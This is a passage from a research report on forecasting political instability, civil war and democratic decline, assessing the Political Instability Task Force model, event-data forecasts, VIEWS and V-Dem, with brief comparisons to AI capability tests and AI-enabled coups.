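| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 (2.2–17.8) |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (0.7–10.2) |
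| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 (2.9–14.9) |
| Major conflict in four or more bordering states | Conflict in three or fewer | 22.0 (3.4–142) |
| Severe state discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When events are this rare, an odds ratio of 6 means roughly six times the risk. The intervals are wide because there were few onsets. For example, only 11 occurred in countries with conflict in four or more neighbours.

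A partial democracy holds competitive elections for its leaders, but the elections aren't fully free and fair or political participation isn't fully open. Factionalism means polarised blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand before its 2006 coup. Partial democracies with factionalism had by far the highest risk of instability. Full autocracies such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia had the lowest, although the difference between them and full democracies was too small to be sure of.

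Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need separate, complicated models for wars and for regime changes. They tried dozens of other variables, including income, inequality, oil exports and the share of young people in the population, but none improved the forecasts much. Neural networks did not do much better either. A well-known 2003 model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin uses variables that include income, population and mountainous terrain. On the same data, those variables identified 71% of onsets, compared with 82% for the Task Force's four variables.

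### What "over 80%" means

Goldstone's (2008) report for policymakers, *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, explains that the Task Force calculates accuracy by averaging sensitivity (the share of crises that the model flags) and specificity (the share of stable cases that it leaves unflagged). A model that flagged 65% of crises and left 75% of stable cases unflagged would score 70%, and a model that never flagged anything would score 50%. But the measure doesn't show how often flagged countries go on to have crises.

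That depends on the base rate:

Precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In the matched sample a quarter of the cases were onsets, because the team chose three controls for each one. In the world, 1.9% were. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, every 1,000 country-years would produce the following:

| | Matched sample | All country-years |
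|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 250 | 19 |
| Onsets flagged | 200 | 15 |
| False alarms | 150 | 196 |
| Precision | 57% | 7% |

Goldstone and colleagues' test of their model supports this. Using only data up to 1994, they estimated the model and ranked every eligible country by its risk for 1995. They repeated this for each year to 2004, adding the newest data each time, and flagged the riskiest fifth of countries. The flags covered 251 of 1,246 country-years and included 18 of the 21 onsets of instability. The other 233 were false alarms, so precision was 7.2%. The two safest fifths, about 500 country-years, contained no onsets. This may have been the more useful result for a government deciding which countries it can safely stop worrying about.

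Some of the false alarms were followed by instability later. If the model flags a country for nine years in a row and the country collapses in the tenth, that counts as nine false alarms and one success. The team estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset of instability within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Accuracy fell only to about 75% when they used data from four years before the onset instead of two. Older data works nearly as well because most of what the model measures changes slowly, which also makes the model better at predicting where instability will occur than when.

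In a report to policymakers, Goldstone wrote that roughly 90% of countries in the riskiest tenth had a crisis within two years. That figure comes from the matched samples. In the test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%. The matched samples have a higher share of onsets, so their top tenth is a more extreme group than the top tenth of all countries. But governments have to assess all countries, and among them, one in the top tenth would probably go two years without a crisis.

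The choice of cut-off also involves an implicit judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. In the matched samples, the team set the cut-off so that the model got the same percentage wrong among onsets as among stable cases. Because onsets are so rare, equal percentages mean very unequal numbers of errors, as with the 233 false alarms and three misses. Whether that imbalance is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Making useful conflict predictions* (Kennedy, 2015), which builds on the Task Force's work, treats the choice of cut-off as a separate problem because onsets are so rare.

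### More recent years

The model did well in 1995–2004, when the fifth of country-years it ranked riskiest contained 86% of the onsets, about 4.3 times the share expected by chance. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on other periods and found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years.

The Arab uprisings, the wave of revolts that began in late 2010, may explain part of the decline in the model's accuracy. They took place in autocracies, and the model gave little reason to expect them because it rates full autocracy as the safest type of regime and partial autocracy as much less risky than factional democracy. But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings alone do not explain the decline, so even if no model could have foreseen them, other causes must have contributed.

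### Other models on the same test

Bowlsby and colleagues found problems similar to those of the Task Force model in two other structural forecasts, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict.

Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, compared several theories that explain uprisings by people's grievances, the resources organisers can draw on, or the openings a political system gives them. Variables about political openings forecast best. The researchers then combined the strongest variables from all the theories to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that explanations of uprisings should put more weight on agency and less on structure. Erica Chenoweth, who helped build the uprisings model, also co-wrote the Bowlsby paper that re-tested it.

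Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) built the armed conflict model in 2009 and in 2011 published a probability of conflict for every country and year up to 2050. They based these forecasts on poverty, education, population, ethnic make-up and the history of conflict in each country and its neighbours. A forecast published in advance is a stricter test than any retrospective forecast, because nobody can adjust the model after seeing the outcome.

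*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts with what happened in 2010–2018. When a probability of at least 50% counted as a prediction of war, the model identified 30% of wars, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. With a cut-off of 30%, it identified nearly 70%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. It correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka, but missed the conflicts in Libya and Syria. Nygård et al. judge that the model can often predict that a war will occur but not when. A longer version of the evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), adds that the model predicted minor conflicts less well than major ones and missed some broad regional shifts.

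These results look much better than the Task Force's, but the PRIO model's task was easier. It forecast whether a country would be at war in a given year, including wars already under way, which tend to continue. The Task Force left out countries with ongoing conflict and forecast only new onsets. Counting ongoing wars also makes the event much more common, which raises precision. If one country in ten were at war, a model that caught 70% of the wars and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the peaceful countries would have a precision of about 69%.

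The PRIO researchers conclude from their check that civil war can be predicted, whereas Bowlsby and colleagues stress how unstable such models are. Both can be right, because a structural model can identify year after year which countries have wars but fail to spot the next country to join them, which matters most for early warning.

### Why did the forecasts get worse?

Part of the apparent decline in the Task Force model's predictive power may be due to its having been tested on an unusually favorable period. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's predictive power varied greatly over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. The model also did worse before 1995, whereas a model that had only become outdated would have done best on the years it was built from and worse afterward.

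The test was also less independent than it sounds. The team estimated the weights of the four indicators for each year's forecast from earlier data only, but they had chosen the indicators after looking at data up to 2003, which already included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. They also rejected at least 38 other variables, and a search that wide over only 117 onsets is likely to pick up some patterns that arose by chance. The other four onsets, which the team added later, are the fairest part of the test. The model put three of them in the riskiest fifth. Picking a fifth of the cases at random would capture at least three of the four about 3% of the time, so the model probably had some real skill, but four cases are too few to show how much.

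Bowlsby and colleagues favour another explanation, drift, in which the relationship between the indicators and the outcomes changed over time. The model's weights still reflect the old relationship, so it can rank countries less accurately. Instability also became less common, with 35 onsets in 1965–1974 and 17 in 1995–2003, but a falling base rate alone makes a model predict too many crises without making its ranking of countries less accurate.

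The model may also have lacked an important variable from the start. It counts wars in neighbouring countries but not protests, and the Arab uprisings spread partly by example. Nygård and colleagues similarly attribute their misses in Libya and Syria to their model's lack of a variable for political upheaval. Leaving out protests would have done little harm to forecasts for earlier decades. Communist governments fell one after another in 1989, but most fell peacefully, and the Task Force doesn't count a peaceful move to democracy as instability. Its data therefore contained few examples from which a model could learn that revolt spreads among autocracies.

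A missing variable is hard to distinguish from drift. If a factor the model omits has always mattered a little and suddenly matters a lot, the model's indicators will seem to have stopped working. Mobile phones and social media, which some researchers credit with a role in the uprisings, could have had this effect. A modeller can add a missing variable once someone notices it, but if the problem is drift, next decade's model may also fail, for reasons nobody has noticed yet.

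Goldstone had offered a more modest explanation in 2008. Whether a country collapses depends on its underlying condition and on a trigger, such as a rigged election or an assassination, which nobody can predict. The trigger makes little difference in very stable countries, which survive almost any trigger, or in very unstable ones, which almost any trigger can bring down. In countries between these extremes, the outcome depends on luck, so even the best structural model will make mistakes. This explains why the accuracy of such models is limited, but it does not by itself explain why the Task Force model did worse in recent years than in 1995–2004. It would do so only if triggers had occurred unusually often in medium-risk countries in recent years. That may have happened in 2011, when one uprising helped set off the next.

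### Does factionalism already include the violence?

The model's strongest indicator uses a category, factionalism, that is partly defined by the violence it is meant to predict. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) examined the Polity project's coding manual, which describes factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mentions civil war as a possible sign of the extreme form. Vreeland was testing an earlier finding that regimes in the middle of the Polity scale are more prone to civil war than full democracies or dictatorships. When he removed the components that contain the factional category, the relationship disappeared.

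In reply, Goldstone and colleagues tested whether factionalism was only a stand-in for unrest by adding direct measures of violence and protest from another data set to the model. If it were, these measures should have made factionalism much less important, but neither the regime effects nor the overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that factionalism captures a polarised relationship among elites rather than violence itself.

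The reply answers part of the objection by showing that the unrest recorded in that data set doesn't account for the result. But the people who scored countries for Polity may have reacted to things the data set missed, such as intimidation at polling stations. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), Baillie, Howe and colleagues nevertheless accept the test as sufficient reason to use regime type in their models.

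Baillie and colleagues point out a separate bias in the outcome measure, since the Task Force never counts a move towards democracy as adverse. They argue that this doesn't distort a model's measured success as long as the regime scores were fixed independently before the forecast. A score for 1960 assigned decades later by someone who knew what followed wouldn't meet that condition. The scale also ends at −10, so a country that scores −8 cannot fall six points. It can still have a revolution or a collapse of central government, but not the most common kind of adverse regime change. For adverse regime changes alone, the odds ratio of factional democracies to full autocracies is 157. Part of that ratio arises only because full autocracies have no democracy to lose.

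Regime type is therefore weaker evidence for structural forecasting than it first appears. If factionalism partly reflects how politicians and their supporters behave, the best predictor in a structural model is partly an actor-level signal. Models built on reported events use such information explicitly. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* notes that scholars have also challenged most of the main findings in the wider literature on regime type and civil war, often because the older measures combine too many different things in one score. The paper uses newer and more detailed data from the Varieties of Democracy project.

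### What survived

When Baillie and colleagues searched a wide range of variables for predictors of instability, the first two they selected were regime type and infant mortality, both among the four indicators. They used the Task Force's outcomes for 1976–2017, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years, and added variables one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the forecasts. The third variable they selected was the number of years since the last instability, and no others improved the forecasts. They doubt that infant mortality causes instability directly, and think it probably stands in for how well a country meets people's basic needs.

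They then tested the three-variable models on data from 2000–2015, which they had kept out of the search. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a model's average precision across all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score about the base rate. The one-year model scored 0.108 on the earlier years and 0.078 on the later ones. If the base rate stayed near 2%, the later score is still about four times that of a random ranking. The two-year model scored 0.115 and 0.084. Its slightly higher scores don't show that it is better than the one-year model, because two years contain about twice as many onsets as one, so a random ranking would also score about twice as high.

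These results are more encouraging than the re-test by Bowlsby and colleagues, but they don't contradict it. The test period includes 2000–2004, when the old model also did well, and a single score for all sixteen years could hide a poor second half. Baillie and colleagues find it reassuring that the later scores fell within the expected range. But for the one-year model, that range ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so a score half as good as theirs would almost have fallen within it.

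More complicated methods did not improve the forecasts. Baillie and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which selects variables automatically. It used 11 variables on average and chose a different set on every run. Its one-year version scored 0.038 on the later years, about half the simple model's score, and its two-year version only matched the simple model. With about a hundred onsets to learn from, a model with more variables is more likely to overfit past data.

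Even the model's successful forecasts gave modest probabilities. For the Central African Republic, the two-year model's forecast for 2002 put the risk of instability at 30%, with a plausible range from 20% to 43%. Instability began in 2003. Had the country been a full democracy with the same infant mortality and history, the forecast would have been 3%, though few real countries have that combination. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, two years before instability began there, the forecast was only 10%, about twice the average for all countries. A forecaster could reasonably have used either number to decide where to send an analyst, but not to announce that a collapse was coming.

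The Task Force model achieved a lift of 4.3 in 1995–2004, its best period, so that figure is optimistic for planning. At the historical base rate of 1.9%, even a lift of 4.3 would make only about one flag in twelve correct. Similar indicators for AI-enabled breakdown would probably do worse at first, because the Task Force had half a century of cases to learn from and an agreed definition of what it was predicting.

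Structural models also need someone to keep collecting their data. Baillie and colleagues left out state-led discrimination because the data on it were last updated in 2009. Without newer data, nobody can now use the four-variable model, published in January 2010, to make new forecasts as its developers designed it.

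## Do signals from actors' behaviour forecast better than structure?

Records of what governments, rebels and protesters are doing can improve a structural forecast, but usually only a little, and forecasts based on these records alone have mostly been less accurate than structural ones. The records ought to help most with timing, since the Task Force's model could identify countries at risk but seldom the year of collapse. Forecasters have tried counts of reported clashes, news text and detailed histories of violence. Their forecasts now predict fairly well where fighting will continue, but still miss most first outbreaks in peaceful countries.

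### Place and timing

Forecasters can't use an indicator that hardly changes to predict when something will happen. The extreme case is the share of a country covered by mountains, which some early models of civil war used. If mountains make war more likely, they do so equally every year.

Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance*, a post on a blog by conflict forecasters, makes this precise by splitting an indicator's variation into two parts. If x_ct is the indicator's value in country c at time t, then

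Σ(x_ct − x̄)² = Σ(x̄_c − x̄)² + Σ(x_ct − x̄_c)²

where x̄ is the average over all countries and times, x̄_c is country c's own average, and each sum runs over all the observations. The first term on the right measures differences between countries, and the second measures changes within countries over time. Only the second can help with timing. For GDP per person it is small. Country averages had a standard deviation of $15,400 around a global mean of $10,684, while a country's figure typically changed by about 2% from one year to the next, give or take six points. GDP can therefore help explain why Mauritania is more at risk than Denmark, but it is almost no help in choosing the year.

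Counts of reported protests and clashes vary about as much within countries as between them, so they could in principle help forecast both where and when breakdown will occur. This variation is necessary for forecasting but not enough, since random numbers also vary and have no predictive value.

Most comparisons of structural indicators and behavioural signals have used AUC, which can be high even when a model can't time events. With monthly data on about 170 countries, more than 99% of the pairs used to calculate AUC match an onset in one country with a month without one in another country. A model that gave each country a fixed score could therefore get a high AUC with no skill at timing.

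### What event data record

Event data are coded records of who did what to whom, and when. Software extracts most of them from news reports. A record might show that police arrested members of an opposition party on a particular day. The best-known collection in this field, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), has more than 300 categories of event, from "deny responsibility" to "engage in ethnic cleansing".

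Most forecasters merge these categories into four: verbal cooperation such as peace talks, material cooperation such as aid, verbal conflict such as threats, and material conflict such as armed attacks. They then count the events in each country each month. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The shape of things to come?*, also counted what governments did to civilians, opposition groups and rebels separately from what opposition groups and rebels did to governments. They left out acts by ordinary civilians against the government, which are less likely to reflect the organisation that a civil war requires.

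The event counts depend on news coverage as well as on what happened. All four kinds of recorded event have become more common since 1996, although researchers broadly agree that violent conflict declined from the mid-1990s. This is probably because news coverage grew, so fifty recorded clashes in a month meant something different in 1997 than in 2012. Chiba and Gleditsch therefore let the effect of each count change over time. Other forecasters divide each count by the total number of recorded events, but then a burst of unrelated news can make a country look calmer.

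### The dispute over escalation

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) make the strongest claim for behaviour. They thought the four broad categories were too crude to capture theories of how conflicts escalate, so they built a small model from more specific interactions between governments and their opponents. They reported that it forecast the onset of civil war better than both models based on countries' structural characteristics and event models that relied less on theory. They concluded that process can substitute for structure over short periods.

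Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) re-examined the work in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and reported several important mistakes. They also found that the main result depended entirely on using smoothed ROC curves.

A ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (the share of quiet cases it flags) at every possible cut-off, and AUC is the area under it. When onsets are rare, the curve is a staircase with few steps. Parametric smoothing replaces the staircase with a curve of a chosen shape, often by assuming that the scores of event cases and quiet cases each follow a bell curve. If the two bell curves are equally wide and their centres are d widths apart, then

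AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The method used to calculate AUC can change the result a lot. For example, the invented model that caught 15 of 20 breakdowns had an AUC of 0.78 by a direct count of pairs. Fitting two equal bell curves to the same flags gives d = 1.56 and an AUC of 0.86, although the model's rankings are unchanged. The gap is unusually large because this model has only one cut-off. Models with finer scores usually show a smaller gap, but even a small gap can change which of two similar models comes first.

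After fixing the mistakes and restoring the ordinary curves, Beger and colleagues found that several of the less theoretical models beat the escalation model. This weakens the case for theory more than the case for behavioural signals, because the dispute is largely about how to choose among recorded events.

Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that the criticisms were misguided or inconsequential and that the choice of curve was subjective. They extended their analysis to other measures of accuracy and reported that their model did as well as the alternatives or better, which is a weaker claim than the original one that it did better.

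Smoothing the ROC curve has some justification, because with few onsets the exact shape of the unsmoothed curve is partly luck. But smoothing also gives a model credit for performance at cut-offs where nobody has observed it, whereas the ordinary AUC only counts the pairs of cases that the model ranks correctly. Each side says the other's conclusion depends on the choice of curve. If both are right, the models are probably too close to separate with so few wars, and this result isn't a good enough reason for a forecaster to abandon structural indicators.

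### Adding events to grievances

Chiba and Gleditsch asked how much events add to a good structural model. They started from a model by Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch that measures grievances between groups, using indicators such as the size of the largest ethnic group that faces discrimination. Built on data from 1960–1999, that model had identified 8 of the 26 conflicts that began in 2000–2009, compared with 4 for a conventional model of country characteristics.

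They rebuilt the model with monthly data and added counts of material conflict. They also separated wars over territory from wars over control of the government. These were the AUCs for forecasting new wars:

| Test | War over | Grievances | Grievances and events | Events alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarters of the data up to 2012 | Territory | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Random quarters of the data up to 2012 | Government | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.660 |
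| Forecast for 2013–2014 | Territory | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| Forecast for 2013–2014 | Government | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.592 |

The events-only model did worst in every row. In 2005, for example, it gave Australia a relatively high risk of civil war, apparently because surfers and young men of Middle Eastern origin had fought at a Sydney beach and the police had responded in force. The model had no information on whether Australia contained an organised group with a serious claim against the state.

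Adding events to the grievance model improved forecasts in three of the four rows. The largest gain was for wars over government, where the grievance model was weaker, but adding events made the 2013–2014 forecast for these wars slightly worse. Chiba and Gleditsch call the contribution of events modest and inconsistent. For wars over territory, threats worked about as well as attacks as a warning, although they had expected attacks to work better.

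The tests weren't entirely fair to events. For 2013–2014, the researchers combined each country's monthly risks into one risk for the whole two years:

Two-year risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₄)

A steady monthly risk of 0.5%, for example, becomes a two-year risk of 11%. The two-year test shows whether a model can identify which countries will have a war in that period, which is mostly a question about place. Predicting a war a month ahead would improve a model's score only slightly. The random quarters, by contrast, make the test too easy, because a model could be trained on years after the ones it was predicting. And the "grievance" model wasn't purely structural, because it included the number of months since the country's last conflict.

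In the same study, only three wars over territory ended in 2013–2014. Events alone scored 0.939 in forecasting these endings and grievances scored 0.515, but such a small sample can easily mislead.

### The live record

Live forecasts are a stricter test. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe forecasts that they began issuing for the Task Force in 2014. The forecasts gave the probability that each country's leader would lose office through a coup, rebellion or protest in the next six months. Ward and Beger combined seven models, each built around one theme. During 2015 they issued new forecasts every month, at most two weeks into the period they covered.

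For January to June 2015, the highest forecast probability of an irregular change was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. Egypt, Ukraine, India, Somalia, Afghanistan and Nigeria followed, at 5.5% to 3.0%. If these probabilities were exactly right, the seven countries together would average 0.3 irregular changes in six months, so in most such lists no country would have one. The forecasters still expected a list like this to include the countries where about half of all changes happened, and a list with 25 more countries to cover three quarters.

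Yemen was on neither list. It ranked 33rd, one place too low for the longer one. President Hadi resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March.

Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) explains how Yemen lost its high rank in the team's forecast. An earlier version had ranked it third for mid-2014. The team then added data from the 1990s, when software could find far fewer news reports, and changed its models to fit. It also replaced some suspicious estimates of the share of Yemenis excluded from power with the last recorded value, which was zero. Any one of these changes was enough to lower Yemen's rank.

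The event data did capture some of the turmoil. Mass protests in August 2014 pushed Yemen to ninth in the ranking for September, the month Houthi rebels took the capital. Its rank then fell to around thirtieth, and the next wave of trouble came after the December data that the forecast used. The behavioural signal therefore appeared four months before the president resigned and had faded by the time it was most needed. The team reported AUCs in the high 0.8s but admitted that it had only begun to make progress on precision.

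Public competitions have produced similar results. The researchers in Oslo and Uppsala who run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) invited teams to forecast changes in the number of people killed in armed conflict. On common measures of accuracy, a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries. The sophisticated models were still the best individual tools for predicting changes, but they tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

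Part of the problem was how the organisers had scored the entries. Fighting kills nobody in 87% of country-months, so a single guess of zero is usually right but of no use to a government. An average is not much better. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2, though only the second should worry a government. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a second competition, in which the organisers therefore asked for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions, using data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

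Some of the entries extended each country's recent history. One based its forecasts only on each country's latest death tolls, and its developers acknowledged that it could not predict a change in trend. Simple models like this are hard to beat on average because most countries change little from month to month.

### New outbreaks and continuing wars

Much of the apparent success of behavioural forecasting comes from predicting that wars already under way will continue. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) reports on a model with fast-changing variables that correctly flagged 199 of 286 conflict cases and raised only 33 false alarms. Its precision of 86% was far above anything the Task Force achieved. Nearly all of the 286 cases must have been continuing wars, because the post reports that only four civil wars began in the test period, although it calls the cases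 onsets. The model did much worse on the four new wars. In the month before each began, it put the probability of war at about one in four for Senegal and one in ten or less for Libya, Nigeria and Syria.

A team that included the economist Christopher Blattman assembled two decades of detailed local records on violence in Colombia and Indonesia, along with hundreds of annual risk factors. Even with this much detail, their models reliably identified places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations a year ahead. In these data, social and economic indicators forecast violence about as well as detailed histories of it, which suggests that the histories were mostly useful for identifying dangerous places.

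Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found something similar for violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They divided the region into squares about 55 kilometres across, built models on data from 2012–2019 and forecast each quarter of 2020. When the models had no data on past violence, adding data on the environment or governance improved them. Once the models included past violence, neither addition made any real difference, and rerunning the same model often changed its score more than swapping one set of data for another.

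Governance may still matter. If bad local government causes violence, last year's violence already reflects it, so adding governance data to a model that includes past violence does little to improve its forecasts. Where no violence has yet occurred, the model lacks this indirect evidence of bad government. Mittermaier and Gottwick point out that past violence can't predict the rare but critical cases of new conflict.

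*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the pattern of past violence across space and time, with no political or economic indicators. It beat the 2020 VIEWS model on all three kinds of violence that VIEWS forecasts. This shows that a model can forecast well on average without structural indicators, but most of the violence in that average occurs in places where there has been fighting before.

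Even close to a war, it is hard to forecast where deaths will occur. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes models that predict higher risk around active fighting but can't reliably identify which map square will have deaths next. One square that they gave only a minuscule chance of violence later had a significant number of deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compared forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and a new model called ShapeFinder predicted that many in each of 8. In fact, 7 squares had more than seven deaths. ShapeFinder's developers presumably chose an example that favours their model, and it could have predicted about the right number of squares without picking the right ones.

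For peaceful countries, forecasters need a signal that appears before anyone has been killed. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh looked for one in 3.8 million newspaper articles. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups words that often occur together into topics. One topic might cover elections and another the army. A forecasting model can then use the share of a country's news that each topic takes up. Journalists may write about rising tension well before anyone fires a shot, and their articles are available the same day, whereas many structural indicators appear once a year. Still, Mueller and Rauh describe predicting the start of conflict in a previously peaceful country as extremely hard.

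Frank (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence*, argues that structural models struggle to predict the onset of war because war comes in two stages. Poor conditions first make people more likely to protest, riot or take up arms on a small scale, and then exchanges between them and the government turn some of these disputes into wars. Structural indicators help predict the first stage, but they predict unrest in general rather than war. Behaviour becomes informative only once there is some unrest to observe. If this is right, whether structure or behaviour forecasts better depends on how far ahead the forecaster has to look.

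### How similar are AI capability tests?

Like event data, results from AI capability tests arrive quickly and can change a forecast within days. But event data record what actors have done, such as making a threat, arresting an opponent or attacking a barracks, while most AI tests measure what a system could do if it tried or somebody asked it to. Such a test is more like a count of a rebel group's rifles than a report that the group has used them. The modest value of event data in forecasting wars is therefore only indirect evidence about the value of capability tests.

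Unlike GDP, capability test results change a great deal over time, but they can't show which ministry or court will fail first because many institutions face the same models.

A closer equivalent to event data would be a dated log of what companies, officials and AI systems have done to particular institutions. In Australia's 2021 dispute with the platforms, Google's threat to withdraw its search service would count as verbal conflict, and Facebook's restriction of news outlets probably as material conflict. The log would have the same problem as ICEWS. If recorded AI incidents doubled in a year, it might mean that incidents had doubled, or that more journalists were looking for them.

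Behavioural records may be least useful for AI-enabled coups. Frank distinguishes wars that grow out of protests from wars that a group plans in secret, but even a secret group has to recruit people before it can fight, and outsiders can notice the recruiting. A leader who could rely on AI in place of soldiers and officials would need to recruit far fewer people, and might do nothing that a newspaper would report until the day of the coup. Forecasters would then have to judge the risk mainly from who has access to the most capable systems and who can check how those people use them.

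## Have structural warnings worked for democracies and financial systems?

Most of the wars and coups that political scientists have tried to forecast happened in poor countries. AI-enabled breakdown could also begin in rich democracies, and it could spread between institutions that depend on the same few suppliers, much as a banking crisis spreads between lenders. Forecasts of democratic decline and financial crises are therefore closer precedents. Forecasts of democratic decline did well in simulated tests, but there is little evidence on whether they work for established democracies. Rapid growth in both borrowing and asset prices preceded many banking crises, but more than half of the warnings based on this pattern were false alarms.

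### Forecasting democratic decline

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute asks experts to score countries on hundreds of features of political life. It sorts regimes into four categories: closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy and liberal democracy. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) forecast "adverse regime transitions", which are drops to a lower category from one year to the next. These can happen in democracies or in countries that are already autocratic. They give Hungary and Poland as recent examples. This outcome includes smaller declines than the Political Instability Task Force's six-point fall on the Polity scale, so it comes closer to a gradual loss of accountability.

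According to V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the project's public page, the models use more than 400 variables, including V-Dem's own scores, GDP, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflicts. The forecasters use data from 2016, for example, to produce a forecast for 2017–2018. They estimate the risk with a form of logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, then take the unweighted average of the three estimates.

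The forecasters tested their models by training them on data from 1970–2009, using 2010 data to forecast 2011–2012, then adding another year and repeating the process. For test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, V-Dem reports an AUC of 0.85 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.45. A random ranking would score about 0.04 on the second measure, because about 4% of countries have a transition in any two-year period. The forecasts therefore scored about eleven times the chance level, compared with about four times for Baillie and colleagues' simple instability models.

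That comparison makes the V-Dem forecasts look better than they are, for a few reasons. V-Dem assigns the categories largely by cutting continuous scores at fixed points, and the models have access to those scores. A country just above a cut-off needs only a small decline to drop a category, so a model can do well by picking out countries near a cut-off. The share of countries with transitions also varied between 1.4% and 10% by year. If the test years were near the top of that range, a random ranking would have scored closer to 0.10, and the forecasts would have been 4.5 times as good as chance. Finally, the simulations used a much later version of the data, so the scores for 2010 may reflect things the experts only learned afterwards.

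Live forecasts avoid that last problem. V-Dem published its first set, covering 169 countries, for 2019–2020, according to the University of Gothenburg's *The V-Forecast Project*. But the accuracy figures on the project's page come from the simulations, not from comparing the published rankings with what followed. Even with a full comparison, the result for one ranking would depend heavily on luck, because at the usual rate only about seven of the 169 countries would have a transition in two years. The page lists 2022–2023 as the current forecast period, so it has no ranking to compare with the changes V-Dem has recorded since then.

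### The United States in 2025

The most prominent of those changes was in the United States. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer counts the country as a liberal democracy, a category it had held for more than half a century. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, which, as Verfassungsblog explains, means that it still has free and fair elections but no longer has strong enough checks on the government. Morgan, Beger and Glynn set out to forecast exactly this kind of one-category drop. The country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in a year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries (*US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*).

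Other rich democracies are declining too. V-Dem identified ten countries that had newly begun to move towards autocracy, six of them in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. These declines aren't necessarily adverse transitions, because a country's scores can fall for years without crossing a cut-off. The scores are also expert judgements, so forecasting V-Dem's categories partly means forecasting what its experts will think.

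The Task Force's older structural model would have given little warning. It would have ranked the United States near the bottom for risk, because the country was a full democracy with low infant mortality and only two land neighbours. This wouldn't necessarily count as a failed forecast, since a drop of one V-Dem category is a much smaller event than those the Task Force was forecasting. But anyone who took the low ranking to mean that American checks and balances were secure would have been wrong.

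Models can't estimate the risk to established democracies well because so few have fallen. Suppose that 25 of them had gone 40 years without a fall, a total of 1,000 country-years. If the true risk were 0.3% a year for each country, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record, so the record can't quite rule that risk out. At that rate, the same 25 countries would average 0.75 falls in the next decade. A model that has learned from poorer countries that wealth protects democracy might give a much lower figure, and the data on rich countries would do little to correct it.

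V-Dem's models should have less trouble than the Task Force's, because their data include Hungary, Poland and similar cases. But they treat a liberal democracy weakening its courts and an autocracy abolishing elections as the same kind of event, though the causes may differ. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents newer models that forecast four types of breakdown separately, month by month.

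Researchers could check whether a model understates the risk for established democracies. If it gave 30 of them a 1% risk each, the expected number of transitions would be 0.3. Three transitions would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, unless they had a shared cause. A single transition would not be strong evidence, since that would happen about a quarter of the time even if every forecast were right. The American case is therefore a good reason to run this check on past forecasts, but one case can't settle whether the model understates the risk.

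### Credit booms and banking crises

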